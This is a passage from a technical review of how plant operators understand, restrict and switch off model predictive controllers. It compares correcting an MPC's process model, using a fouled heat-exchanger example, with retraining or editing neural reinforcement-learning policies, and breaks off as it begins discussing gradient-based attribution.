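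Siang and O'Connor give three main reasons why staff switch off or restrict model predictive control (MPC). Staff may not understand the objective or may find the solution counter-intuitive, engineers may have set the economic costs incorrectly, or they may have left inconsistent gains in the model. Siang and O'Connor don't count cases, so the share of justified switch-offs is unknown, but a plant that treats every switch-off as a training problem will miss real faults. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which 33 per cent of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem.

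Operators also have good reason to turn off advanced control in abnormal situations. For *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) visited more than five refineries and recorded operations there for over a week. They found that advanced control was either fully on or fully off, and that staff typically turned it off when something serious went wrong because it was no longer appropriate. The operator then took over a plant that the optimiser had been holding close to several limits, so conditions could deteriorate quickly.

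Simple loops also respond badly in abnormal situations, but operators can sometimes work around them. Krebsbach and Musliner describe a cracking unit that lost half its combustion air. The reaction temperature fell, and the temperature loop would have responded by adding more hot catalyst, which worsens the problem when air is short. The official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add more catalyst. An operator can understand this workaround because the loop has one measurement and one valve. It would be much harder to find a setpoint that reliably steers an MPC with a hundred variables.

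### Clamped limits

Operators can also disable much of an MPC without switching it off. They do this by clamping, or narrowing the range within which the controller may move a variable. Suppose the operator of the heated tank restricts the steam to between 270 and 290 kW because an earlier move looked too large. When the incoming water cools to 15 °C, the tank needs 315 kW, but the MPC can supply only 290 kW. The tank settles at 56.4 °C, and the controller appears not to be responding to the low temperature.

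Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. At one refinery, operators had left a large optimisation scheme switched off for quite a while. He found that they had unknowingly caused its poor performance by gradually clamping most of the limits until the optimiser had no freedom left.

Operators often clamp a variable for a sensible reason, such as a faulty instrument. Elnawawi and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people forget to restore the old limits. The controller then has to use another variable instead, and may cut the feed rate. The operator on shift sees the cut, but the cause may be a limit that someone else changed two weeks earlier.

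A few sites prevent this by locking some of the limits, so that operators can only switch MPC on or off and change the few limits they need. Boder sees an advantage in this, because engineers must deal with the underlying problem when operators switch MPC off. However, good operators lose the chance to manage constraints themselves, and most plants let operators change limits freely.

### Displays that show the limits

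In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what a job requires people to notice, remember and decide. They found that the displays of the time, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively help operators monitor, diagnose or adjust MPC. In the paper-machine example, an operator with such a display might have to find the section 5 limit on one page and connect it with a moisture reading on another.

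Guerlain and colleagues' redesigned display, the Elucidator, relied on two principles. Representation aiding means drawing information so that people can see the important relationships without working them out from numbers. Workspace management means arranging screens so that users don't have to hunt for what they need. They concluded that good interface design can make advanced automation easier to understand and much less complex to operate. Industry contacts told Elnawawi and colleagues that the product was not taken up as widely as expected. Elnawawi and colleagues also found many of the original problems still present in commercial packages some twenty years later.

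Elnawawi and colleagues used data from the Burnaby cracker to build new tools. Each variable has a measurement, a target and two limits, which gives more than 400 trends that someone might have to inspect during an upset. Their Dynamic Constraint Map replaces most of these with one coloured grid. Each row is a variable, each column is a moment in time, and the colour shows whether the variable is free, at its upper limit, at its lower limit, out of service or given up by the optimiser. A second grid shows whether each gain is positive (green) or negative (red).

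They tested the tools on two past upsets. In one, the controller had suddenly reduced the feed rate target. Removing every variable whose limit status had not changed cut the list from 108 to about 30. The remaining trends led to a distillation column well downstream of the feed. Light hydrocarbons had probably built up in it, and the controller had raised the column's steam for several hours to keep the composition within limits. The steam increased the pressure drop across the column, and the controller then cut the feed at the front of the unit, a connection that someone watching only the feed would have been unlikely to guess.

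The other upset has the same structure as the paper-machine example. The temperature at the outlet of the cracking reactor kept dropping because MPC was using it to keep a pressure difference above a safety limit that prevents hydrocarbons from flowing backwards. The variable MPC would normally have adjusted had reached its own limit, so the controller lowered the reactor temperature, which had the next lowest cost in its objective function.

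These cases show that an engineer can reconstruct the reasons for an MPC move from records the plant already keeps. They are weaker evidence about operators, because Elnawawi and colleagues designed the tools mainly for control engineers and collected informal comments from plant engineers rather than running a formal usability study. Their method also requires considerable process knowledge, and it uses only steady-state gains, so it ignores how quickly variables respond.

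### Matching each limit with the variable that holds it

Siang and O'Connor try to shorten this investigation. The linear program chooses a corner with equal numbers of free manipulated variables and controlled variables at their limits. Their method pairs each free manipulated variable with one of those controlled variables, so that a person can read the result as "the steam is holding the purity at its lower limit".

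The calculation starts from shadow prices. The shadow price of a limit is the change in the optimiser's total cost if the limit is relaxed by one unit. For a controlled variable $j$ at its limit, it is

$$\lambda_j = \sum_i c_i\,\big[G_A^{-1}\big]_{ij}$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of moving the free manipulated variable $i$, and $G_A$ is the part of the gain matrix that connects the free manipulated variables with the controlled variables at their limits. Each term in the sum is one manipulated variable's contribution. After rescaling the contributions so that units don't matter, an assignment algorithm finds the best overall set of pairs.

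Their small example has two manipulated variables, here called A and B, and two controlled variables, here called P and Q. A contributes the most to the shadow prices of both P and Q, so it is the leading candidate to be paired with either. The algorithm pairs A with P because B works against the limit on P. It pairs B with Q because B contributes almost as much as A to Q's shadow price.

Siang and O'Connor then applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from an industrial controller with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables. The three most common states of each manipulated variable accounted for more than 99 per cent of its behaviour. One variable held the same controlled variable at its upper limit 99.4 per cent of the time, while another spent more than half its time at its own lower limit. A table of these states lets an operator see at a glance whether the controller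 is doing something unusual. If the steam to a column normally controls the product's purity and suddenly switches to controlling the pressure drop across the column, the column may be flooding, which would explain why the controller is cutting the steam.

However, the pairs are an interpretation, and there is no independent standard to check them against. Siang and O'Connor chose their scaling because it gave the most sensible pairs on real controllers. They also show that changing the costs can change the pairs without changing the optimum, so an operator could see a new explanation for the same decision. They do not report testing the pairs with operators.

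### Simulated control rooms

Lindscheid and colleagues built an environment for testing whether better displays change operators' trust and their ability to monitor MPC. It combines a simulated chemical process under nonlinear MPC, an editor for quickly building new interfaces, and a simulated control room.

*A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)* (Ranjan and Kaisare, 2020) describes a similar environment with two stirred reactors and a separator. The reactors turn a raw material into the desired product, but at high temperatures the product reacts further into an unwanted by-product. MPC controls the product's composition by choosing temperature setpoints, which PI loops (PID without the derivative term) track. During disturbances and equipment failures, participants use a screen like those in real control rooms and a table of the MPC's actions. The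 software records every keystroke and mouse movement, and researchers can add eye tracking or measurements of brain activity.

This is a suitable task because MPC sometimes has to lower a temperature to get more product, which can look wrong to someone who expects heat to speed things up. The table also resembles the displays that Guerlain and colleagues criticised, so it could serve as a baseline for better ones. Ranjan and Kaisare observed in 2020 that few studies had tried to measure the difficulties operators have with MPC. They mention observations of different people using the system in their conference abstract but give no results, and Lindscheid and colleagues likewise present their work as an environment for future experiments. Most knowledge about operators and MPC therefore still comes from practitioners.

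### Explanation methods applied to MPC

Since 2024, several groups have applied methods developed for explaining machine learning to MPC. Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches*, propose to show operators how much each input contributed to a move. They apply the method to the MPC itself rather than to a neural network trained to imitate it, arguing that explaining the network instead could lose important information.

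In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) object that assigning credit to a controller's inputs misses the main reason for many MPC moves, which lies in the future. In their example, a greenhouse is at 22 °C and has an upper limit of 25 °C. Strong sun is forecast, and without cooling the temperature would reach 28 °C three steps later, so MPC starts cooling now. A method that uses only current conditions can't explain this. Including the forecast among the inputs would help, but a list of credits still wouldn't identify the temperature limit as the reason for cooling.

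Their own method looks for that limit. It combines a diagram of how the process variables affect each other, the shadow prices from the optimiser, and delayed cause-and-effect patterns in past data. It checks possible reasons in a fixed order, starting with safety limits and ending with historical patterns, and selects the first that the evidence supports. It also solves the control problem again without the action to test whether this would violate a limit. A language model then turns the result into a few sentences.

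Naagarajan and colleagues scored the explanations by their similarity to reasons written by people. On the greenhouse, their method scored 0.478 on a scale up to 1, against 0.311 for LIME, a standard method that fits a simple model around a single decision. After two or three days of adjustment for each application, the score rose to about 0.88. Removing any of the three sources of evidence lowered the greenhouse score by about a third. The historical patterns did not help on the chemical process, where the method scored 0.406 with them and 0.415 without them. Experts gave the explanations middling ratings of 3.43 out of 5 for clarity and 3.21 for trust.

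The method needs access to the optimisation problem and its limits. Naagarajan and colleagues leave to future work its use with learned controllers that have no such model. A well-documented MPC at least contains the information needed for an explanation, even if the operator's screen doesn't show it.

Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, studied an optimiser that recommends pressure and speed settings for a machine that crushes ore between rollers. It isn't MPC, but it uses an explicit model in a similar way. Their method uses Shapley values to divide a change in the recommendation among the changes in inputs and targets. Because the model is explicit, they can calculate how the best setting responds to each input without repeatedly solving the optimisation, which takes about 8 seconds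 instead of 6 minutes.

In one case, the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. The explanation attributed a fall of about 3.5 bar to a request for coarser product and a rise of about 0.5 bar to coarser ore. Three experts found such explanations helpful overall, but skipped the detailed breakdown and went straight to the recommendation. The raw Shapley values confused people who didn't know the method, and the experts preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Darm and colleagues then put a one-sentence summary first and left out the raw values. Informal comments from three experts are not enough to establish what operators in general need, but the reactions are plausible for people who have to act quickly.

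The method works only when the best setting lies away from all limits, so it cannot yet explain the paper machine, where the puzzle arises because one steam pressure has reached its limit.

### What operators need to see

Forbes and colleagues recommend preparing operators by showing them the path MPC predicts for the process, highlighting the limits that keep a variable off target, and discussing simple examples of surprising but correct behaviour. For the paper machine, a predicted trajectory would show the size-press moisture levelling off 0.2 points below its setpoint. The operator would know that the controller had predicted this and that the moisture wouldn't keep falling, but not why the controller leaves the error uncorrected.

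The active constraint partly explains the controller's action. A marker on the section 5 steam would show that it is at its upper limit, and a link from that marker to the section 4 steam would show which variable is compensating. To judge whether the compensation is sensible, the operator also needs to know that it makes the size press 0.2 points too dry but leaves the reel 0.4 points too wet instead of 0.5. An operator who knows that the size press is causing problems that night may reasonably disagree with this trade-off, and can then ask for different weights or limits instead of switching off the whole controller.

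Designers can also make the controller easier to follow. Forbes and colleagues suggest splitting a large MPC into several smaller ones where the parts of the process interact little. If an operator removes a variable from a large controller, the controller recalculates everything and may move variables that seem unrelated. A smaller one can surprise operators in fewer ways, and they can turn it off without losing control of the rest of the unit. Boder agrees that operators are more likely to switch off a large controller unnecessarily. Splitting the controller sacrifices some optimisation, but Bainbridge's argument for methods people can follow would support that trade.

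Predicted trajectories can mislead operators, because a forecast from a wrong model looks as convincing as one from an accurate model. A display can reduce this risk by plotting earlier forecasts next to what the plant actually did. If the tank's MPC repeatedly predicts a rise of five degrees and the temperature rises only four, the operator has a specific reason to doubt the controller and can report the gap to the engineer. The gap alone doesn't show whether the cause is the model, a sensor or an unmeasured disturbance.

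## Correcting a process model and correcting a neural policy

When a controller's forecasts are consistently too high or too low, an engineer has to find the faulty part and fix it without disrupting the rest. In simple cases, this is fairly easy with MPC because its process model consists of numbers that the engineer can compare with plant records. A neural policy usually produces no forecast to compare, and none of its weights represents a property of the plant. A hypothetical fault in a steam heater illustrates the difference.

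### A fault in the gain

A steam valve heats a stream of product in a heat exchanger. Engineers often describe such a response with a first-order model with dead time. If the valve opens by $\Delta u$ per cent, the temperature rise after $t$ minutes is

$$y(t) = K\left(1 - e^{-(t-d)/T}\right)\Delta u, \qquad t \ge d$$

The gain $K$ is the eventual temperature rise for each per cent of valve opening. The dead time $d$ is the delay before the temperature starts to change, and the time constant $T$ is how long it then takes to complete 63 per cent of the change. When the engineers installed the MPC, they measured a gain of 2 °C for each per cent, a dead time of 2 minutes and a time constant of 10 minutes, so a 5 per cent step should raise the temperature by 10 °C. Since then, fouling (deposits in the exchanger) has cut the gain to 1.4, and the same step raises it by 7 °C.

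Twelve minutes after the step, the model predicts a rise of 6.3 °C, but the thermometer shows 4.4 °C. That gap alone doesn't identify the fault, because a slower response or a longer dead time would give nearly the same reading.

| Minutes after the step | Model's prediction (°C) | Plant with gain 1.4 | Plant with time constant 17 min | Plant with dead time 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
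| 12 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 22 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Eventually | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

With the lower gain, the measured rise is 0.7 times the predicted rise at every point. With the slower response, the ratio starts near 0.65 and increases towards 1, and with the longer dead time it starts near 0.24 and increases faster. The steady ratio of 0.7 therefore indicates that the gain is wrong. The engineer changes the gain from 2 to 1.4 and leaves the other two numbers unchanged, and the MPC now calculates that a 10 °C rise needs a 7.1 per cent step.

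The ratio shows which number is wrong but not the physical cause, since low steam pressure could also reduce the gain. Forbes and colleagues insist that engineers should try to understand the process change behind a new model, because otherwise they can't properly support the updated controller.

The same comparison corrects the operator's mental model. An operator who learned the unit when it was clean expects a rise of about 2 °C for each per cent the valve opens. If the valve opens by 7 per cent for a 10 °C rise, they may conclude that the MPC has become too aggressive. The engineer can tell them that each per cent now gives 1.4 °C. The operator can then correct their belief about the plant and, because the MPC calculates its moves from the same number, know what to expect from the controller.

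This only works if people can understand the model. Forbes and colleagues report that practitioners commonly use first-order models with dead time unless there is strong evidence that they need something more complex. These models fit the plant a little less well, but someone who isn't a control expert can judge whether a gain, a delay and a time constant are plausible, and can adjust them by hand. Most users can't do this for the parameters of a higher-order model. The people who maintain an MPC are often not the experts who installed it, so over ten years the plant may well run better with a slightly less accurate model that they can check.

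### Finding the faulty part of a larger model

An industrial MPC may contain hundreds of such responses. Suppose a second valve also warms the stream, with a gain of 1 °C per per cent. If only the first valve moves and the temperature rises less than predicted, the engineer knows which response to check. But suppose the MPC always opens both valves by the same amount, and the temperature rises by 2.4 °C per per cent instead of the predicted 3. The first gain may have dropped from 2 to 1.4, or the second from 1 to 0.4. The records fit both explanations, so someone has to move the valves separately to find out which is right.

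Forbes and colleagues write that when a large MPC performs badly, it may be hard to tell which submodels need updating, and testing all of them takes a long time or disturbs production. They count this as another reason to split large controllers, since a small one has fewer submodels to check.

Changing a number also fails if the equation has the wrong form. Suppose the gain is 2 °C for each per cent of valve opening when the opening is small, but falls as the valve opens further. If an engineer fits a single gain to last week's data, the model's predictions will be wrong again next week, when the unit runs at a different load. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) lists signs of this kind of failure. Errors may stay large after re-identification, which is re-estimating the model's parameters from new data. The fit may improve on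 the data used for it but not on fresh data, or the estimates may change a lot when the data window shifts slightly. The paper advises against repeating re-identification indefinitely when this happens. The plant can switch to a cautious backup controller, narrow its operating range, stop the process, or ask someone to revise the model. The signs show only that the structure may be wrong, so a person still has to work out what is missing.

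When a gain depends on load, the corrected model can still be readable. Engineers divide the operating range into regions and give each its own gain, as paper mills do for groups of paper grades. They can then correct the gain for high load without changing the gain for low load.

### The same fault under a neural policy

Suppose the engineers had instead trained a neural policy in a simulator with the original gain of 2. The network receives the product temperature, the target, the feed temperature and the current valve position, and returns a new valve position. With two hidden layers of 64 units, it contains 4,545 adjustable numbers, none of which is the gain. The gain affected every simulated response during training, so it influenced nearly all of these numbers, as did the reward and the simulator's dead time and disturbances.

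When the target rises by 10 °C, the policy opens the valve by 5 per cent and the temperature rises by 7 °C. The policy may then open the valve further because an error remains, or it may leave the valve where it is if this combination of readings almost never occurred in the simulator and the network happens to return the same position. The engineer can see that the temperature fell short of the target but cannot compare it with a forecast, because the policy made none. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* calls ordinary RL policies uninterpretable for a similar reason: an action gives no information about the decisions that will follow it.

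If the team kept the simulator, the engineer can still diagnose the fault. They enter the recorded valve moves, compare the simulated temperatures with the measured ones and find the same ratio of 0.7. Correcting the simulator also requires changing one number. But this doesn't change the policy in the plant, which doesn't use the simulator. The engineer has to retrain the policy, check it and install it. Without a simulator, they have to collect new plant data and retrain on that, and the gain may never appear as a number.

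Retraining can change behaviour that was fine. Suppose the fouling matters only at high flow, and the new data come mostly from high flow. Training pushes the policy towards a 7.1 per cent step to raise the temperature by 10 °C. Since the same weights also produce its actions at low flow, the policy may begin to make the larger step there too, which would raise the temperature by 14.3 °C instead. An engineer who changed a single gain for the whole MPC would make the same mistake, but could see it in the MPC's forecasts before the next low-flow run and could avoid it by using a separate gain for each region.

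Retraining is also harder for the operator. After the MPC correction, the engineers can explain the change in one sentence. After retraining, they have to say that the valve will open further for large rises and that other responses may also have changed. Running the old and new policies on a few thousand recorded situations and listing where they disagree is a sensible precaution, but it covers only those situations. An operator who has spent months learning the old policy by watching it doesn't know which parts of that knowledge still apply.

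### What a value function predicts

RL training often does produce one kind of forecast. The critic estimates a value function, which is the total discounted reward the policy can expect from a given state onward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

A team could keep the critic after training and display its reward estimate. If the plant's actual reward is then much lower than the estimate, something has changed.

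The estimate combines all future reward into one number, so it can't show what has changed. In the fouled exchanger example, suppose the reward each minute is minus the squared distance from the target, the discount factor is 0.99, and the controller makes a single 5 per cent valve step and then holds it. The total is −623 on the clean plant and −1,646 on the fouled plant. A plant with the correct gain but a time constant of about 36 minutes would also give roughly −1,646, and so would one with a dead time of about 13.5 minutes. The three faults are easy to tell apart in the temperature record.

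An engineer can learn somewhat more from the critic by checking it at every step, because the moments when its estimate suddenly worsens help narrow down the cause. If they all follow large valve moves, the plant model may be wrong about the valve's effect. But an increase in feed disturbances, or a new energy price in the reward, would also make the estimate wrong, even if the plant model were correct.

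MPC has a value function too. *Empowering Optimal Control with Machine Learning* (E, Han and Long, 2022) defines the optimal value function as the lowest total cost still achievable from a given state, and explains that MPC uses a rough approximation of it to account for costs beyond the end of its forecast. Unlike a neural policy, MPC also stores the predicted temperatures and valve positions behind its total, so an engineer can go through them one by one and find where the forecast went wrong.

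### Fine-tuning and editing a trained policy

Retraining can start from an existing policy. Lawrence and colleagues describe pre-training in simulation and then fine-tuning on the real system as an efficient way to handle a mismatch between the two, but they also rate RL as slower to adapt than methods such as MPC.

In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated stirred reactor. They trained a policy with a reactor volume of 7.08 m³, changed the volume to 6.90 m³ and continued training. Fine-tuning gave better results than training a new policy on the changed reactor. Their conclusion that online fine-tuning is safe under such a mismatch seems too strong, because they changed one parameter by about 2.5 per cent, used another simulation as the "actual" process, and didn't report whether the policy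 became worse anywhere else. Their training algorithm limits how far the policy can move in a single update, which prevents sudden jumps but doesn't confine the changes to the states that need them.

Robotics researchers have recently tried much more targeted repairs. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports a direct edit to the weights of a robot policy that misread an instruction. A compact version of the edit, equal in size to 0.16 per cent of the policy's parameters, raised successes from 19 to 102 out of 128 trials. It fixed 86 failures and broke 3 cases that had worked. The edit also improved results on two other tasks, though on one of them it broke 9 cases while fixing 31. It did no detectable harm on the rest of the 15 tasks the researchers tried.

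This is evidence that engineers can correct a neural policy without retraining it wholesale. It is less encouraging for the heat exchanger, because the edit copied a correct behaviour that the network already had. The robot already performed well when people worded the instruction explicitly, whereas a policy trained only on a clean exchanger has no correct behaviour to copy for a fouled one.

*REDIRECT* (2026) points out that existing tools for adapting policies don't determine where to edit or what should replace the defect. Its method compares recorded episodes, finds where the bad ones branch off from the good ones, and uses a good continuation as the target for the repair. This requires some good episodes, and there may be none when someone discovers the fouling.

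A third approach changes the network's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights alone. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) splits this activity into features and adjusts a few of them to steer a group of robots. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) did something similar to help small drones avoid collisions, and found that the edits had to preserve the activity related to each drone's dynamics, because otherwise the policy commanded movements the drone couldn't make. So networks can contain usable information about the physics of what they control, but researchers have to find it by experiment. Neither paper turns this information into a number that an engineer could set, the way they could set the gain to 1.4.

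*Kintsugi* (2026) stores a policy for simulated household tasks as named rules. When the policy failed, the researchers could trace the failure to a missing rule and add that rule. Each repair took a family of tasks from complete failure to complete success, with no losses in the families already solved. A separate check accepted an edit only if it improved the target and preserved protected behaviour. Engineers could apply the same test to a retrained neural policy, though they would have to choose the protected cases by sampling. Household tasks with a few discrete steps are much easier to divide into rules than a continuous process.

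### Where MPC falls short of the simple example

In the worked example, the valve moved once and the temperature visibly fell short. In a running MPC, feedback often hides the model's error. Many MPC programs treat the gap between prediction and measurement as an unknown disturbance and add it to their later forecasts. On the fouled exchanger, an MPC that still uses a gain of 2 opens the valve by 5 per cent, and the temperature ends up 3 °C short. If the MPC waits for each move to settle, it next opens the valve another 1.5 per cent, which brings the total rise to 9.1 °C, and a few smaller moves bring it to 10 °C. The model's gain is still wrong, but the temperature is on target because the MPC adds a hidden correction of −4.3 °C to its forecasts.

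The correction fits only that operating point. If the operator lowers the target to a rise of 5 °C, the MPC applies the same −4.3 °C and sets the valve at 4.6 per cent, and the rise is 6.5 °C instead. *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) points out that the disturbance estimate arrives late and doesn't carry over to other states. An operator would see the controller hold a steady target well but handle target changes badly, and would have no obvious reason to suspect the gain.

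Learned policies can hide plant changes in the same way. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) trained a policy with integral action, like the integral term in PID, to control the height of the plasma in a fusion device. Without retuning, the policy followed the same reference on simulations of four different plasma discharges, but the overshoot was 6.2 mm on one discharge and 36.8 mm on another, and it was largest on the discharge used for training. A frozen policy therefore doesn't need a repair every time the plant changes. The fouled exchanger might cause no trouble until the valve reaches its limit.

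Re-identifying the model may also require tests on the plant. Under good control the valve barely moves, so routine records contain little information about its effect. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* that collecting enough informative data may even require pausing operation. Forbes and colleagues describe a less disruptive method, in which software adds small valve steps while the MPC keeps running. On a catalytic reformer at a Saudi Aramco refinery, the software moved seven inputs at once and finished in about four days, much less time than the original test had taken. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) proposes correcting part of the model from routine data alone, to postpone such tests rather than replace them.

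Plants often lack the people to do this work. When Forbes and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco had more than 100 MPCs at 20 facilities, with a small central group overseeing them and engineers at each site checking them more often. Software could estimate new models and load them automatically, but engineers still had to select the data, catch wrong estimates of dead time, and examine any model that would strongly affect the controller. In the monitoring scheme Forbes and colleagues describe, specialists review model quality monthly to quarterly. If a process gain drops in January, the model could easily stay wrong until April. Forbes and colleagues add that most chemical processes change slowly, which makes such a delay more tolerable.

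Some newer MPCs use models that nobody can read. Mallick and colleagues simulated a district heating network whose MPC used a recurrent neural network as its process model. No weight in that model represents a gain either. They compared the controller's efficiency, cost, constraint violations and heat demand over 12-hour windows with 35 days of acceptable operation. When the figures stayed abnormal for three days, RL adjusted the MPC's costs and constraint margins. The system re-identified the model only if that failed.

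In tests of three faults, RL tuning restored acceptable performance when the supply water was 1 °C cooler than the controller had requested and when demand moved slightly outside the range of the model's training data. In the third test, demand moved much further outside that range, and tuning failed but re-identification succeeded. The scheme makes economic sense, but it has a drawback for operators that the paper does not discuss. In the two cases that tuning solved, it left the process model unchanged and made the controller more cautious to compensate. Any forecast on the operator's screen would have remained wrong, and operators couldn't have used it to understand why the controller's moves had changed.

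### Whether a better model always gives a better controller

Mallick and colleagues also point out that predictions can get worse without any loss of control performance. Someone who has just corrected a model is more concerned with whether better predictions will improve control.

In *On the improvement of model-predictive controllers*, Féret, Gepperth and Lambeck (2023) argue that a more accurate prediction model always improves a model-predictive controller (MPC). They controlled simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and three connected water tanks. For each, they compared an MPC that used a neural network as its model with an otherwise identical one that used the simulation itself and so predicted perfectly. The perfect model gave better control. They recommend that researchers improve prediction models without testing them inside a controller.

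Their experiment does not support such a broad claim. It compares one imperfect model per system with a perfect one, and presents the results only as plots of single runs. It is hardly surprising that the perfect model does better. To show that every improvement helps, they would have needed to test several models of different accuracy. If a more accurate model had produced worse control, that would have refuted the claim.

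Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, had already produced such a case. They took a neural model of the cart and pole that achieved a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score for predicting the next step rose slightly. This deliberate attack doesn't show how often the problem occurs by accident. They also examined 1,000 ordinary models of the cart and pole, and found no clear relationship between reward and accuracy over the full range of states. Reward was more closely related to accuracy on data from expert runs.

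The heat exchanger shows how this can happen without an attack. Suppose that in routine operation the feed temperature shifts the product temperature by up to 10 °C, while the valve moves by no more than half a per cent. One model has the correct valve gain but misjudges the feed effect by 20 per cent, so its errors reach 2 °C. Another has the correct feed effect but still uses a valve gain of 2 instead of 1.4, so its errors never exceed 0.3 °C. The second model predicts routine operation far better, but when the operator asks for a 10 °C rise with a steady feed, a controller using it opens the valve by 5 per cent and delivers only 7 °C. With the first model, the controller would deliver the full 10 °C.

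Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, describe the same problem for process optimisation. If the model's structure is wrong, the parameters that minimise prediction error may give a wrong estimate of how much a change in operating conditions would help. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, derive the conditions a predictive model must satisfy for decisions based on it to be optimal, and show that fitting the data as closely as possible doesn't guarantee them.

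Correcting the gain from 2 to 1.4 is still worthwhile, because the MPC uses that gain directly to size its moves. But after a correction, an engineer should check the controller as well as the forecasts, particularly if a program has adjusted many parameters at once. Operators can also infer only so much from a display of past forecasts, because a good record on quiet days is weak evidence of how well the controller will handle a large change.

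### Reinforcement learning that keeps a model

Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, include explainability among nine obstacles to using RL outside the laboratory. They argue that the people who own and operate a system need reassurance about what the controller is trying to do, especially when it finds an unexpected way to control the system, and a way to trace errors to their origin. Some of the other obstacles make that tracing harder. For example, there is usually no sensor to measure wear in a pump or build-up in a pipe, so the policy's inputs show a change in the plant's behaviour but not its cause.

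They suggest model-based RL as one way to help. The program learns a model of the process, and some versions use it during operation to simulate several courses of action before choosing one. These simulations can give people some idea of what the controller's action was meant to achieve. On the exchanger, such a controller could display its expected rise of 10 °C, and the engineer could compare that with the actual rise of 7 °C, just as with MPC. A controller that plans with a learned model at every step and applies only the first move is a form of MPC.

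The learned model, however, is usually a neural network, so the engineer can measure its gain by simulating a 5 per cent valve step but can't correct it by typing in 1.4. They have to train the network on new data and check that its other responses haven't changed. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a model trained to predict one step ahead can become inaccurate over long forecasts as its errors accumulate, and operators of slow processes need long forecasts most. Other versions of model-based RL use the model only to train a policy, which then runs without it, so the engineer has the same problem as with the simulator.

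### Separating the causes

The RL controllers that plants find hard to correct usually combine reinforcement learning as the training method, a neural network, and the absence of a running model. People often blame reinforcement learning for all of these difficulties, but cases with only one or two of the three features help to separate their effects.

A neural network trained without RL has some of the same problems. Engineers can train one to copy an MPC and return nearly the same actions with much less computation. E and colleagues report that such networks can fail to stabilise a system even when they copy the MPC very accurately, and that some designers keep an MPC as a backup for this reason. If the plant's gain changes, the engineer must correct the MPC, generate new examples and retrain the copy. Scattered parameters and side effects from retraining therefore come from using a neural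 network rather than from RL.

A readable policy without a model has a different weakness. Suppose the controller is the rule "open the valve by 0.4 per cent for each degree of rise wanted". Its designer might have obtained it by minimising

$$(r - K\,\Delta u)^2 + \lambda\,(\Delta u)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta u = \frac{K}{K^2+\lambda}\,r$$

where $r$ is the rise wanted and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large moves. A gain of 2 with a penalty of 1 gives 0.4, and so does a gain of 2.5 with no penalty. When the temperature falls short, the engineer can easily raise the 0.4, but they can't tell from it whether the designer misjudged the plant or wanted gentle moves. MPC keeps these two numbers apart. The rule also makes no forecast that could reveal a change in the plant. These losses come from leaving the model out of the running controller, and making the policy readable does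 not recover them.

RL training causes less of the difficulty of correcting a controller than its reputation suggests. When RL only tunes a PID controller or an MPC, the engineer can still see which parameters changed. But Lawrence and colleagues note that RL's results depend on extensive tuning and vary considerably between implementations, so two training runs after the same correction may produce different policies. And when a team trains directly on plant data, there may be no simulator to correct.

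For a plant that already runs a neural policy, the missing forecast is probably the easiest of these losses to repair. Engineers can keep the simulator running beside the controller, feed it the policy's actual valve moves, and plot the simulated temperature next to the measured one. On the fouled exchanger, the plot would show the same ratio of 0.7, and the operator could correct their model of the plant in the same way. To predict the policy's next moves, the simulator would also have to run the policy, as it does in explanations built from simulated futures.

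## Explaining a trained policy by its inputs

Engineers can experiment on a trained policy by feeding it readings and recording its actions, even if the plant has kept neither the simulator nor the critic from training. Feature attribution methods build on this by dividing the credit for an action among the input measurements. A review cited in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) lists attribution and decision trees among the most common ways to explain RL.

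Suppose a policy runs an air compressor at 40 per cent load on average. One night the pressure is low and the demand forecast is high, and the policy sets the load to 75 per cent. The operator wants to know which of the two inputs caused the increase.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to change one input by hand and watch the action. For a policy $\pi$ with inputs $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the effect of changing input $j$ by $\delta$ is

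$$\Delta_j = \pi(s_1,\dots,s_j+\delta,\dots,s_n)-\pi(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

Engineers need only a copy of the policy that they can run away from the plant. They don't need its weights.

The result depends on the values of the other inputs. With an average forecast, going from average pressure to tonight's pressure might raise the load by 10 percentage points, from 40 to 50 per cent. The same change might raise it by 20 points with tonight's forecast, from 55 to 75 per cent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since seven inputs with ten values each give ten million cases. Engineers therefore have to choose the cases that matter.

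### Taking the gradient

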